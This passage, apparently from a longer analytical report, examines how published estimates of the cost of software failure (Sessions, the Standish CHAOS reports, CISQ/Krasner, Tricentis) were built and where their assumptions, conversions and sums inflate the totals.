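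The infinite mean cannot be literally true, because no organisation can lose more records than it holds. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) shows how to calculate a finite average in such cases by adding an upper limit, but the answer depends on the limit. Maillart and Sornette also counted records, not dollars. If the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, the tail of financial losses will be lighter than 0.7 implies. The weight of the tail matters greatly to insurers because they rely on averages becoming steadier as they add policies. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), researchers had yet to give insurers a proven way to judge which heavy-tailed cyber risks they could safely pool.

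### What helps, and what each remedy loses

The easiest remedy is to publish the median next to the mean. Florêncio and Herley treat a mean more than three times the median as a warning sign and would ignore any estimate that comes without a median. The FTC published medians and the thresholds for the top 10 and 5 percent of victims because a few large values moved the average so much. But a median can't replace the mean in calculating a total. Multiplying the FTC's median of $500 by its 8.3 million victims gives $4.2 billion, about a quarter of the FTC's own estimate, because the calculation leaves out most of what the worst-hit victims lost.

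An analyst can also report how much of the total comes from the largest one, five or ten cases. This shows how many answers the total depends on. In a sample as small as NIST's 98 banks and credit unions, the top 1 percent is a single firm. But a sample that misses the largest losses also understates their share. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) examines this bias at α = 1.1, where even 100 million observations are a small sample.

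Fitting a tail also allows for losses larger than any in the data. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies this method to deaths in war, and its fitted average was almost three times the sample average when the data included smaller conflicts. But the fitted average is very sensitive to the tail exponent, α. For IT projects that cost more than double their estimate, Flyvbjerg and colleagues put α at 1.35, give or take about 0.2. The average in that tail is 2.8 times its starting point if α is 1.55, and 7.7 times if α is 1.15.

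Trimmed estimates instead discard or cap the largest values. This protects against a false claim of $25,000, but it removes real losses just as readily. At α = 1.2, dropping the top 1 percent of cases removes 46 percent of the true total.

A subtler method is the median of means, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) review in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*. The analyst splits the sample into groups, averages each one and takes the median of those averages. For 95 percent confidence their formula gives 30 groups, so one false claim distorts only one average in 30 and barely moves the result. This makes a very large error much less likely. But at α = 1.2 about five group averages in six will be too low, so their median will almost always be too low.

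The method's estimates also settle as slowly as ordinary averages do. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, in the worst case, no estimator can improve on that rate when the variance is infinite. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) also proves a lower bound that applies to every estimator, including trimmed means. Better statistical methods can limit the effect of bad answers, but they can't recover information about large losses missing from the sample.

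The remaining option is to look for the large cases directly. The Federal Reserve did this in its survey of household wealth, adding 438 households from two very rich groups, with median fortunes of $50 million and $300 million, to a general sample of 3,824. An analyst of software failures could similarly list the biggest known failures, check each against company accounts, and use a survey only for the rest. This costs more than a questionnaire and misses large losses that companies keep secret. The alternative is a much bigger survey. A US government survey measured credit card fraud with 56,480 respondents, and Florêncio and Herley calculated that measuring phishing losses as accurately would take more than a million.

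## Multiplying assumed rates

Some totals involve no survey of losses at all. The analyst multiplies a few published or assumed rates and applies the product to GDP. Roger Sessions did this in 2009 for failed IT projects, and the press soon rounded his $6.18 trillion a year to $6.2 trillion. He used the figure to introduce a white paper, and Sessions (2009), in *The IT Complexity Crisis*, promised readers a cure as well as a diagnosis. His calculation has four rates:

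**0.0275 × 0.66 × 0.65 × 7.5 ≈ 0.089 of GDP**

### Where the four rates came from

| Rate | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0275 | Share of GDP spent on hardware, software and services | An industry alliance's figures: 6.4% of GDP goes on information and communications technology, and 43% of that on these items |
| 0.66 | Share of that spending in projects "at risk" | The US federal budget for 2009, which Sessions assumed to represent the world |
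| 0.65 | Share of at-risk projects that fail | Middle of an assumed range of 50% to 80% |
| 7.5 | Indirect cost per dollar of direct cost | Middle of an assumed range of 5 to 10 |

Together, the 0.66 and 0.65 imply that 43 percent of the world's IT spending goes into projects that fail. Sessions put world GDP at $69.8 trillion, which makes IT spending $1.92 trillion and the failed part $824 billion. As Techdirt noted, he seems to treat each failed project as a total loss, although a company can sometimes reuse part of the work. Multiplying the $824 billion by 7.5 gives $6.18 trillion.

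Sessions wrote that a failure has both a direct cost, which is the investment itself, and an indirect cost 7.5 times as large. By that reasoning, he should have multiplied by 8.5, which gives $7.0 trillion. His headline figure includes only the indirect cost, so all of it depends on the multiplier. Using the World Bank's figure for 2009 world GDP, about $61 trillion, would instead lower his headline figure to $5.4 trillion.

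### What the 66 percent measured

Sessions had described the 66 percent as a share of federal IT dollars. Bruce Webster, a consultant who had spent 15 years working on troubled IT projects, traced the figure to its source and reported in *The Sessions paper* (2009) that it was a share of projects. The budget for 2009 covered 810 major IT investments and classed 535 of them as "not well planned and managed". Those 535 accounted for about $27 billion of a $71 billion IT budget, or 38 percent.

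*Integrating Services with Information Technology*, the budget chapter published by the U.S. Government Printing Office, explains how a project got onto this "Management Watch List". (Its text gives the number as 585, but only 535 fits its table.) Budget officials scored the business case for each investment and listed those with weak performance measures, cost tracking or security. They could list a project because its manager's rating differed between two forms, or because an inspector general had found fault with its agency's security procedures. They did not record whether projects had failed. The government kept a separate list of high-risk projects and described even those as "not necessarily at-risk".

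The watch list also shrank as agencies corrected their paperwork, from 263 projects to 84 during fiscal year 2007 and from 346 to 134 during 2008. Webster calculated that the remaining projects made up 6.5 percent of the federal IT budget at the end of 2007 and 13 percent at the end of 2008. The table shows how each version of the share changes Sessions's total if the other rates stay the same.

| "At risk" share | What it measures | World total |
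|---|---|---|
| 66% | Listed projects as a share of major investments, 2009 budget | $6.2 trillion |
| 38% | Money in those projects as a share of the IT budget | $3.6 trillion |
| 13% | Money in projects still listed at the end of 2008 | $1.2 trillion |
| 6.5% | Money in projects still listed at the end of 2007 | $0.6 trillion |

The lower totals are not better estimates of what failure costs. A project could leave the list by improving its documents and still fail later, so the list can't be used to estimate a failure rate, whether high or low. Webster's argument that the shrinking list contradicted a failure rate of 65 percent therefore doesn't hold.

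Webster's objection to applying the federal figure to everyone else was stronger. In his experience, companies spend most of their IT budgets on keeping existing systems running and 20 percent or less on new projects. Sessions applied his rates to all spending on hardware, software and services. If he had applied them to only 20 percent of that spending, his total would have been $1.2 trillion, even with the 66 percent figure unchanged.

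Sessions also claimed in the white paper that the failure rate was rising by about 15 percent a year, and he warned of a "total IT meltdown" within about five years. He cited the same budget document for the 15 percent figure, but Webster could not find the number there.

### Many multipliers from one tax agency

Sessions's only evidence for the multiplier of 7.5 was the US tax agency's fraud-detection system. According to Webster, the white paper compared two years of fraudulent refunds, totaling $1.788 billion, with $185 million of spending on the system, a ratio of almost 10 to 1. Using one year of refunds gives 4.8 to 1. These ratios are very close to the ends of Sessions's assumed range of 5 to 10, so the range may simply come from counting the same case over one year and over two.

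Official records cast doubt on the losses Sessions used. The $894 million for 2006 comes from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which had estimated only $318.3 million in March 2007. Sessions assumed the same loss for the second year, but the IRS stopped more than $1.2 billion of fraud in 2007, according to Fox News' *IRS Issued $1B in Fraudulent Refunds in 2007*, compared with $412 million in 2005, when the system last worked fully. TIGTA did find that the IRS might have failed to stop another $742 million in 2007, but it attributed this to limited resources.

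The $185 million is doubtful too. The agency had used the system since 1994, and it was still the main frontline defence more than twenty years later, according to TIGTA's *IRS's Electronic Fraud Detection System Replacement Process Needs Improvement* (2015). The 2006 failure was in a redesign of that system. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report* put the resulting waste at "more than $20 million" in payments to contractors. The table gives the ratio of indirect to direct cost for each combination.

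| Indirect cost | Compared with $185 million | Compared with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $318.3 million (first estimate for 2006) | 1.7 | 16 |
| $894 million (later estimate for 2006) | 4.8 | 45 |
| $1.788 billion (two years, as in the white paper) | 9.7 | 89 |

Sessions's method gives a world total of $1.4 trillion with a multiplier of 1.7, and $37 trillion with a multiplier of 45, which is the later official loss divided by the official waste. The larger total is more than half of the world's output that year.

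A tax agency is also a poor model for other organisations. This one collected about $2.5 trillion a year, so a fault in its systems could cost more than most companies handle. Webster had seen many failed projects where the firm kept using its old system and lost little. He pointed out that Sessions's range excluded ratios below 5.

Even a good sample of ratios could mislead, because the formula needs an average weighted by spending. Suppose two projects fail, a $1 million project that causes $10 million of indirect costs and a $9 million project that causes $9 million. The simple average of the two ratios is 5.5, which would imply $55 million of indirect costs on $10 million of spending, when the actual total is $19 million.

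### How errors grow in a product

When an analyst multiplies rates, their relative errors multiply too. If each of four rates is 20 percent too high, the total is 1.2⁴, or 2.07 times what it should be. If each is 20 percent too low, the total is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent of what it should be. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

**ln(total) = ln(a) + ln(b) + ln(c) + ln(d)**

On this scale the errors add up. If they are independent, some cancel, and the typical combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four independent errors of about 20 percent then typically produce an error of about 40 percent in the total, compared with 107 percent when all four are too high.

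With the lowest values of the disputed rates (6.5 percent at risk, 50 percent failing and a multiplier of 5), Sessions's formula gives $0.3 trillion. With the highest (66 percent, 80 percent and 10), it gives $10.1 trillion, about 32 times as much. The three rates probably don't all lie at the same end of their ranges. Combining the ranges by the square-root rule narrows the result to roughly $0.5 trillion to $6.1 trillion, and Sessions's published total is just above the top of that range.

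Most of the spread comes from the at-risk share, which varies by a factor of ten. The failure rate varies by a factor of 1.6 and the multiplier by a factor of 2. Someone who learned the exact failure rate and multiplier would therefore still face a tenfold range. (This uses Sessions's own range for the multiplier. The tax agency's records would support a much wider one.)

The square-root rule also assumes that the rates are independent, but two of them are related here. The more loosely an analyst defines "at risk", the smaller the share of at-risk projects that will fail. Sessions took the at-risk share from a list that covered two thirds of major federal projects, some of them listed because of paperwork, and then assumed a failure rate that would suit a list of the worst cases.

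### Sessions's defence

In the white paper, Sessions asked readers not to "get overly focused on the exact amounts". He thought he might be off by 10 or 20 percent in either direction and said the magnitude was what mattered. His own ranges for the failure rate and the multiplier allow a much larger error. With the 66 percent fixed, they give totals from $3.2 trillion to $10.1 trillion, or from 49 percent below his estimate to 64 percent above it.

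Todd Williams, a reader of Sessions's blog, took the argument further and said it didn't matter whether the figure was $3 trillion or $6 trillion. That is reasonable if the only claim is that failed IT projects waste a great deal of money, since even $0.3 trillion a year would support it. But Sessions also told a critic that IT failures cost more than the financial meltdown, and that comparison depends on the figure.

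He answered doubts about the multiplier by explaining that indirect costs are the return lost when a project fails. Economists would accept that as a real cost, but 7.5 is a remarkably high return. On his figures, 57 percent of IT spending succeeds. If successful projects earn what the failed ones would have earned, the average dollar spent on IT returns about $4.28, even after the failures. It is hard to see why companies with returns like that would spend so little on IT. Kim and Orzen's fivefold return has a similar weakness. Webster noted that managers had long disputed whether new computer systems earn any significant return at all.

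### The CHAOS figures

Sessions guessed his failure rate. An analyst who wants a published one will usually come across the CHAOS reports, which the research firm Standish Group has issued since 1994. Standish calls a project successful if it finishes on time and on budget with all its planned features, challenged if it finishes but misses at least one of those targets, and failed if the organisation cancels it or never uses it.

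In the first report, 16 percent of projects succeeded, 53 percent were challenged and 31 percent failed. Large companies did worst. The shares for them in Project Smart's *Chaos Report* (2014), a reprint of the original, imply that only 9 percent of their projects succeeded, compared with 28 percent at small companies.

The most widely quoted number from that report is an average cost overrun of 189 percent. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found three incompatible descriptions of this number in Standish's publications. In one, challenged projects exceeded their estimates by 189 percent. In another, they cost 189 percent of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89 percent. The third included cancelled projects in the average. Of 50 web documents they sampled, half gave the overrun as 189 percent and half gave a version that amounts to 89 percent.

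Either number is far above what others had found. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found an average overrun of 33 or 34 percent. Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown of overruns by size and got about 89 percent, so Standish may have misread its own result. Standish also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget, which would push the average up.

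Standish's sample may explain more of the gap. In a later edition, Standish wrote that it had asked executives in 1994 to "share failure stories". When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked Standish how it chose its projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free.

Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, defended the figures in a 2006 interview with Hartmann, *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*. He said that the survey did not ask for failed projects and that Standish paid its respondents so that people with an agenda would not dominate. He described the first survey as a mass mailing that was "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level", although a low response makes a sample less random. Johnson also said that the methodology had "always been public", which is hard to reconcile with the answer Jørgensen and Moløkken received.

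The early results were also unstable. From 1994 to 1996, the failure rate rose from 31 to 40 percent while the average overrun fell from 189 to 142 percent. InfoQ reported that Standish was concerned enough to leave the 1996 survey unpublished while it investigated. The average overrun then fell to 69 percent in 1998 and 43 percent in 2002. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubted that the industry had improved so fast and suspected that Standish's samples had become more representative.

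Another criticism, which would apply even to a perfect sample, is that Standish's definitions measure forecasting as much as performance. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied those definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect how the projects had gone. A company that doubles every budget before approving it will have almost no overruns, while one whose forecasts are too low as often as too high will go over budget on half its projects. Averaging their results gives a number that describes neither company. Johnson acknowledged part of this problem when he told Hartmann that Standish had to watch for "sandbagging", or padding a budget to avoid failure.

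*The Problem With Standish* (Sessions, 2009) objects that CHAOS should count money instead of projects, because large projects are more likely to fail. In its example, a department runs six projects with a total budget of $1 million. Four succeed, but the two that fail had budgets of $50,000 and $700,000, so 75 percent of the money is lost. The objection is a good one, but it applies equally to Sessions's own 66 percent figure, which was also a count of projects. He admitted that he had never read the CHAOS report, which cost $1,000. When he told readers that Standish did not separate projects by size, Williams replied with a passage from the 2009 edition that did.

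### Late projects as total losses

CISQ used CHAOS for one part of its $2.08 trillion total for 2020, the cost of unsuccessful projects. Krasner started with $1.6 trillion of American IT spending and assumed that 25 percent of it, or $400 billion, went to development. In CHAOS 2020, 35 percent of projects were successful, 47 percent challenged and 19 percent cancelled. Krasner multiplied the $400 billion by the 65 percent that were not successful and got $260 billion.

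This counts the entire budget of every late or over-budget project as lost, even if the software went into use and worked. Fourteen years earlier, Johnson had told Hartmann that combining challenged and failed projects was "misleading", because a project that overran by $1 million might still be worth more than it cost.

Cancelled projects alone account for $76 billion. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, by Moløkken and Jørgensen, reports average overruns of 30 to 40 percent in surveys other than Standish's. At those rates, overruns make up 23 to 29 percent of what finished projects cost, or $75 billion to $93 billion of the remaining $324 billion. Adding them brings the total to between $150 billion and $170 billion, about 60 percent of CISQ's figure. Even that may be too high, since some projects go over budget only because the budget was unrealistic. But if large projects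 fail more often, as Sessions argued, the share of money lost is higher than the share of projects that fail.

CISQ's claim about the trend is even weaker. CISQ reported in its press release, *Software Quality Is Crucial to Delivering Value to Organizations, U.S. Economy* (2021), that the cost of unsuccessful projects was up from $177.5 billion in 2018, and called this a 46 percent rise in the report itself. Yet the share of projects that were challenged or cancelled had fallen from 71 to 65 percent over those two years.

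The increase came from a change of base. For 2018, as CISQ explains in an appendix, Krasner took 25 percent of IT workers' total wages, which he estimated at $1 trillion. For 2020, he took 25 percent of all IT spending, which also includes hardware and services. The 2020 report also gives a 2020 wage estimate of $1.2 trillion. Using that instead of total spending gives $195 billion for unsuccessful projects, 10 percent more than in 2018.

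The same appendix repeats the claim that 52 percent of projects "will cost 189% of their original estimates". This is almost word for word one of the three descriptions of the 1994 number that Jørgensen and Moløkken had found. Even if the claim were true, the overrun would be only 47 percent of what those projects cost, but Krasner counted their full cost for 2018.

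## Reusing figures that others have published

Unsuccessful projects account for only an eighth of CISQ's $2.08 trillion total for 2020. Three quarters of it, $1.56 trillion, is the cost of operational failures, such as outages and data breaches in software already in use. Krasner took totals for these failures that others had published and adjusted them for country and year, rather than surveying companies. Along the way, the description of what the numbers measured changed.

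### From "impacted" assets to lost revenue

The $1.56 trillion goes back to Software Fail Watch, Tricentis's yearly count of software failures reported in the news. According to Applause's *$1.1 Trillion In Assets Were Impacted By Software Failures In 2016*, Tricentis found that failures in 2016 had "impacted" 4.4 billion people and almost $1.1 trillion in assets. An asset can be affected without being lost. If the ticketing software fails for a day at a museum that owns $500 million worth of paintings, the failure affects an institution with $500 million in assets, but the museum may lose only $20,000 in ticket sales.

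A year later, Tricentis called its $1.7 trillion figure "lost revenue", as did the company's Wayne Ariola in *3.6 Billion People Affected by Software Failures Last Year*. Krasner called it "financial losses" in his 2018 report, in a passage that matches TechRepublic's *Software failure caused $1.7 trillion in financial losses in 2017* almost word for word. CISQ, in its 2020 report, and Krasner (2021), in a set of slides, described the figure as assets again.

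Tricentis may have measured the same thing in both years and changed only the description. The $1.7 trillion averages $5.4 billion for each of the 314 companies involved, which would be ordinary as a large company's assets but extraordinary as its losses in a year. From 2016 to 2017, the total also rose by about 60 percent, while the number of failures rose by 10 percent, the number of people affected fell by 18 percent and the time lost fell by 15 percent. Krasner did not explain in either report how Tricentis had assigned a dollar value to a failure.

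### From the world in 2017 to the United States in 2022

Tricentis did not break down its total by country. Krasner assigned 75 percent of it to the United States, because the country produces about 75 percent of the GDP of the English-speaking world and the stories came from English-language media. This gave $1.275 trillion, which he used as the cost for 2018. But English-language media also report on failures in Japan and Germany, so the true American share is probably lower.

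For 2020, CISQ calculated the American cost in two ways and published the higher result. It assumed that failures increase as fast as the amount of software, by 7 percent a year, or 22.5 percent over three years. That raised the world total from $1.7 trillion to $2.08 trillion. CISQ then "conservatively" assigned a third of this to the United States, or $686 billion.

In the next paragraph, however, CISQ returned to its 2018 estimate of $1.275 trillion and put the cost for 2020 at about $1.56 trillion. It did not show the calculation, but raising $1.275 trillion by the same 22.5 percent gives exactly this result. CISQ had therefore gone back to the 75 percent share. With the $686 billion instead, its headline figure for 2020 would have been $1.2 trillion. (It is a coincidence that the world total for failures in the news and the American total for all poor software quality both came to $2.08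 trillion.)

CISQ described the change since 2018 as "a 22% growth over 2 years", but it had assumed this growth rather than observed it. The 22% covers three years of new code at 7 percent a year. Two years at that rate would have given $1.46 trillion.

For 2022, CISQ added 15 percent for inflation and got $1.8 trillion. The whole derivation is:

**$1.7 trillion × 0.75 × 1.07³ × 1.15 ≈ $1.8 trillion**

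CISQ's estimate of the American cost for 2022 is thus higher than the world total it was derived from, and it is based only on failures that made the news in 2017. The adjustments are also inconsistent. Up to 2020 CISQ allowed for growth in the amount of code but not for inflation, and after 2020 it did the reverse.

### Testing $2.8 billion per failure

CISQ divided the $1.7 trillion by the 606 failures and got an average of $2.8 billion. That is a ten-digit figure, but Krasner had introduced the total under a heading about "9-digit failures", meaning those that cost at least $100 million. The three CISQ reports also describe dozens of well-known failures and give a cost for some of them.

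| Failure | Cost given | Compared with $2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 Max crisis, up to March 2020 | $18.7 billion | 6.7 times |
| Boeing Starliner test flight, 2019 | $410 million | 15% |
| Theft from the crypto trading firm Wintermute, 2022 | $160 million | 6% |
| SolarWinds breach, costs to SolarWinds | $90 million | 3% |
| Home Depot data breach, settlement with US states | $17.5 million | 0.6% |
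| Wrongful foreclosures at Wells Fargo, money set aside | $8 million | 0.3% |
| 40-minute outage at Amazon, 2013 | $4.8 million | 0.2% |

Several of these amounts cover only part of the cost. The SolarWinds breach, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software, also cost affected companies an average of $12 million each, according to CISQ. About 100 companies are known to have been affected, which adds $1.2 billion, but the total is still less than half of $2.8 billion.

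Only the 737 Max is above the average. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system acting on faulty sensor readings overrode the pilots. The $18.7 billion cost includes $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines and $6.3 billion in extra production costs. CISQ conceded that the 737 Max case was "not exactly a classic software failure", since the software was meant to compensate for the aircraft's unstable design. Losses of $1.7 trillion in 2017 would have required 91 crises of this size.

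An average far above the typical loss is not suspicious in itself, because losses from failures have a heavy tail and a few giant ones could explain it. But even if ten of the 606 failures had each cost as much as the 737 Max crisis, the other 596 would have had to average $2.5 billion.

Krasner also reproduced results from a more direct source, a study by IBM and the Ponemon Institute (a research firm) of what IT disruptions cost a company per minute. Multiplying the cost per minute by the average length gives $1.1 million for a minor disruption, $4.3 million for a moderate one and $14.2 million for a substantial one. The average failure in the news would have cost about 200 times as much as a substantial disruption. Krasner left the study's results out of his total because he saw no simple way to convert them into a national cost.

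The way Tricentis counted downtime could partly explain its high total. It counted 268 years of downtime, an average of 161 days per failure, and $1.7 trillion spread over that time is about $720,000 an hour. That rate is believable, since CISQ cites losses from $90,000 an hour in the media sector to $6.48 million at large brokerages. But very few companies stop working for 161 days. Tricentis would have reached a total of roughly this size if it counted the months in which a product had an unrepaired flaw as downtime and then applied the cost of a full outage.

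The other is share prices, which Tricentis says it examined. CISQ reports that Boeing's shares lost $28 billion in one week after the crashes, well above the $18.7 billion that the crisis had cost by March 2020. A fall in share price partly reflects the repair bills and compensation that investors expect, so adding it to those costs counts them twice. Share prices also seldom fall far enough to produce a loss of $2.8 billion. CISQ notes that companies lose about 1 percent of their market value in the week after news of a cyber incident, which amounts to $2.8 billion only for a company worth $280 billion.

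The American part looks no more plausible when compared with the size of the industry. By Krasner's figures, failures that made the news cost the United States more than the $1 trillion it paid all its IT workers in 2018.

### How a potential gain became an annual loss

Krasner had a second estimate of operational failures in the 2018 report, which he took from Kim and Orzen. Their $3 trillion was the potential gain from halving $1.2 trillion of wasted IT spending, but Krasner described it as "the global impact of IT failure". He assigned 31 percent to the United States, in line with its share of world IT spending, and added 3 percent a year for six years:

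**$3 trillion × 0.31 × 1.03⁶ ≈ $1.11 trillion**

This counts money that companies might have gained as money that software failures cost them. Suppose a family throws away $1,200 of food a year. If it halved the waste and spent the $600 it saved on a course that raised its income by $3,000, it would be $3,000 better off, but that doesn't mean spoiled food costs it $3,000 a year. Applying Krasner's steps to the $1.2 trillion of waste gives $444 billion for the United States, and even that figure measures wasted spending of every kind rather than damage from software that failed.

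The $1.11 trillion is close to the $1.275 trillion from Tricentis, but neither confirms the other, because one started as a count of news stories and the other as a forecast of what firms could do with their savings. Their closeness also depends on the shares Krasner chose. If he had assigned 31 percent of Tricentis's total to the United States as well, he would have had $527 billion, less than half of $1.11 trillion.

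Krasner seems to have used two figures for failures in the same report. His summary of the main problem areas gives $1.275 trillion, but in the chart that breaks down his headline figure, failures have a 37.46 percent share, which fits $1.11 trillion. Two years later, CISQ gave $1.275 trillion as its 2018 estimate and raised it by 22.5 percent to get its 2020 figure. Starting from $1.11 trillion would have made the 2020 figure $1.36 trillion, or $200 billion lower.

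### The cybercrime forecast

CISQ believed that even $1.8 trillion was too low for 2022. Its main argument was based on the cost of cybercrime, which it put at $6 trillion to $7 trillion worldwide. It assigned 24 percent of that to the United States, in line with the country's share of world GDP. The lower end of the range gave $1.44 trillion, or 80 percent of the $1.8 trillion. CISQ thought it "doubtful" that all other operational failures made up only the remaining 20 percent, so it concluded that the true cost must be higher.

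The cybercrime figure comes from Cybersecurity Ventures, a security market research firm. In 2020, CISQ linked to a page on the firm's site for a forecast that cybercrime would cost $6 trillion in 2021. In Synopsys' *Software Quality Issues in the U.S. Cost an Estimated $2.41 Trillion* (2022), Krasner said that cybercrime "is predicted to cost the world $7 trillion in 2022", and Synopsys linked that number to the same firm. CISQ's cross-check presented these predictions as estimates, saying that the cost "was estimated at" $6 trillion to $7 trillion. CISQ did not explain in either calculation how Cybersecurity Ventures made its forecasts, so readers have no sample, definition of cybercrime or list of losses to check.

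CISQ's own reports also contain far lower figures. In 2020 CISQ assigned 32 percent of the $6 trillion, or $1.92 trillion, to the United States, and acknowledged that other studies put the American total at about $100 billion to $200 billion. Krasner's 2018 report cites the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which estimated $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016. Victims who complained to the FBI in 2019 reported losses of $3.5 billion. Complaints certainly miss a great deal, but $1.92 trillion is about 550 times as much. If cybercrime cost $100 billion to $200 billion, it would make up 6 to 11 percent of the $1.8 trillion, and the cross-check would give no reason to think the total is too low.

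CISQ argued that insurers are in the best position to collect reliable data on cyber losses, and it cited an average premium of $1,500 a year for $1 million of cover. At that price, insurers would need to sell 1.3 billion policies, about four for every American, to collect $1.92 trillion. The comparison is rough because policies exclude many losses and cap the rest, but a gap this large is hard to explain by exclusions alone.

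The cross-check also assumes that software flaws cause all cybercrime. But CISQ attributed the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline to a stolen password, and in 2020 it stated that employee misdeeds caused 34 percent of cyberattacks in 2019. If those attacks cost as much on average as the others, excluding them reduces the $1.44 trillion to about $950 billion.

Between 2018 and 2022, CISQ used five different shares to convert world totals into American ones. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each share to Tricentis's $1.7 trillion.

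| Report | World total | American share | Reason for the share | Share of $1.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tricentis, $1.7 trillion | 75% | GDP of English-speaking countries | $1.275 trillion |
| 2018 | Kim and Orzen, $3 trillion | 31% | World IT spending | $527 billion |
| 2020 | Tricentis, raised to $2.08 trillion | One third | None beyond "conservatively" | $567 billion |
| 2020 | Cybercrime, $6 trillion | 32% | World IT market | $544 billion |
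| 2022 | Cybercrime, $6–7 trillion | 24% | World GDP | $408 billion |

CISQ had a reason for most of these choices, but it used the highest of the five shares in its headline figures for 2020 and 2022. Any of the other four would have reduced its estimate of the cost of operational failures by more than half.

### The argument from unreported failures

CISQ's defence is that better data do not exist. Most organisations do not record what poor software costs them, and CISQ cites a 2017 study in which 35 percent of IT executives had no idea what system failures cost their business. Companies also have good reasons to keep failures quiet, and in 2018 Krasner asked about "all those failure stories that don't make the news". He acknowledged that his work was a "first order approximation" and not a new scientific study.

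He is right that a count of news stories misses most failures. But the failures it includes could still account for most of the cost because, as CISQ noted, those that reach the media are probably the most damaging. His argument also corrects only for missed failures, not for the possibility that the $2.8 billion average is many times too high.

If CISQ's $686 billion for American failures in the news were correct, unreported failures would have had to cost another $874 billion in 2020 to justify $1.56 trillion. That would take 312 hidden failures of $2.8 billion each, and a company can't easily hide a loss of that size from its shareholders. The same sum could also come from about 820,000 hidden failures that each cost as much as a minor disruption in the IBM and Ponemon study. That possibility is much harder to rule out in a country with millions of businesses, and it is the strongest version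 of Krasner's case.

In 2002, NIST tried to measure small, unreported failures by asking companies about all their bugs, including those nobody outside had heard of. It estimated that bugs cost users $38.3 billion a year. The $874 billion estimate is 23 times as large, but the ratio proves little by itself because the economy came to depend far more on software in the two decades between the estimates. Still, if most of the cost comes from hundreds of thousands of small failures, the way to estimate it is to survey a sample of companies, despite the problems with surveys. The study of IT executives suggests that this is feasible, since 65 percent of them apparently had at least some idea of their costs.

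The argument also conflicts with CISQ's claim that hidden costs are 6 to 50 times the observable ones. Krasner described the best-known failures as the tip of an iceberg. If the $1.275 trillion from failures in the news were the observable part, the hidden part would be between $7.7 trillion and $64 trillion, compared with an American GDP that Krasner put at $20.4 trillion for 2018. Either the ratio is wrong or the observable part is much smaller than $1.275 trillion, and the documented cases suggest the latter.

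CISQ's 2022 report built on its own earlier estimates, and its method began "Assuming that our cost estimates in 2020 were close". Black Duck, which sells software security tools, promotes the report on its website with the claim that poor software quality costs the United States "at least $2.41 trillion". The page lists technical debt among three problems that CISQ identified as "driving up this cost", but CISQ left technical debt out of the $2.41 trillion.

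## Adding categories together

To reach CISQ's total for 2020, Krasner added together the costs of operational failures, unsuccessful projects and ageing "legacy" systems. In 2018 he had also included bug fixing and technical debt. Such a sum is correct only if every dollar of loss belongs to exactly one category, but a single failure can easily fit several.

### How a sum counts a loss twice

Suppose a faulty security patch crashes a hospital's appointment system and costs the hospital $50,000. An analyst who counts that cost under both "outages" and "security failures" will report a total of $100,000. National figures can overlap in the same way. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (2021) cites A$3.1 billion in direct costs from identity crime in 2018–19 and A$634 million in reported scam losses in 2019. If a thief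 tricks someone into revealing passport details and then empties the victim's bank account, both figures may include the loss.

Several firms can also record the same loss. If a payment company's software fails on Mother's Day, a florist may lose $800 in profit. If the payment company then compensates the florist and an insurer reimburses the payment company, each of the three will have recorded an $800 loss. Those losses add up to $2,400, but only $800 of profit was lost. Similarly, CISQ's figure for the 737 Max crisis already includes Boeing's compensation to airlines, so adding the airlines' own losses could count up to $8.3 billion twice.

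Transfers inflate a sum even when each one is counted only once. Say a ticketing site overcharges 1,000 concertgoers by $20 each, keeps the money and spends $3,000 of staff time answering complaints. The customers have lost $20,000 and the company has gained it, so society is worse off by $3,000. An analyst who counts the customers' loss but not the company's gain reports $23,000, and one who also adds a $20,000 fine, also a transfer, reports $43,000.

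Including a stock in an annual total causes the largest error when the total is published every year, because the same amount is counted each time. If a landlord puts off a $30,000 roof repair and leaks cause $2,000 of damage a year, adding the unpaid repair to each year's damage gives $32,000 a year, or $96,000 over three years. The actual cost over those three years is $6,000, plus $30,000 if the landlord ever repairs the roof.

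Protection spending is harder to handle because some of it belongs in the total. A shop would lose $10,000 a year to thieves if nobody watched the door. It hires a guard for $3,000 a year and then loses only $2,000, so theft costs it $5,000 a year. Adding the guard's pay to the $10,000 gives $13,000, which the shop could never lose because it either pays the guard or suffers the full losses.

### How large the overlap can be

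Even an analyst who knows nothing about the overlap can put limits on it. If each category is a real loss and its amount is right, then

**largest category ≤ combined loss ≤ sum of all categories**

The combined loss ranges from the largest category's loss, if that category contains all the others, to the sum of all the categories, if none overlap. Ignoring the small difference in dates, the two Australian figures therefore combine to between 3.1 and about 3.7 billion dollars, so overlap makes little difference to the total in this case.

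The exact total for two categories is their sum minus their overlap. With three, subtracting the overlap of each pair removes the losses common to all three entirely, so the analyst has to add them back once. If three categories are $10 million each, and each pair shares $4 million, of which $3 million is common to all three, the combined loss is 30 − 12 + 3, or $21 million.

The limits also show how far overlap can exaggerate a total. A sum of five equal categories could be five times too high, but a sum in which one category makes up two thirds can be at most 1.5 times too high. The limits do not correct for transfers, stocks or a bad estimate within a category, since those errors would remain even if nothing overlapped.

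### CISQ's sums

The table shows CISQ's figures for each category in billions of dollars. The second column gives the 2018 figures as CISQ printed them two years later, and the last column follows the method CISQ describes for 2022.

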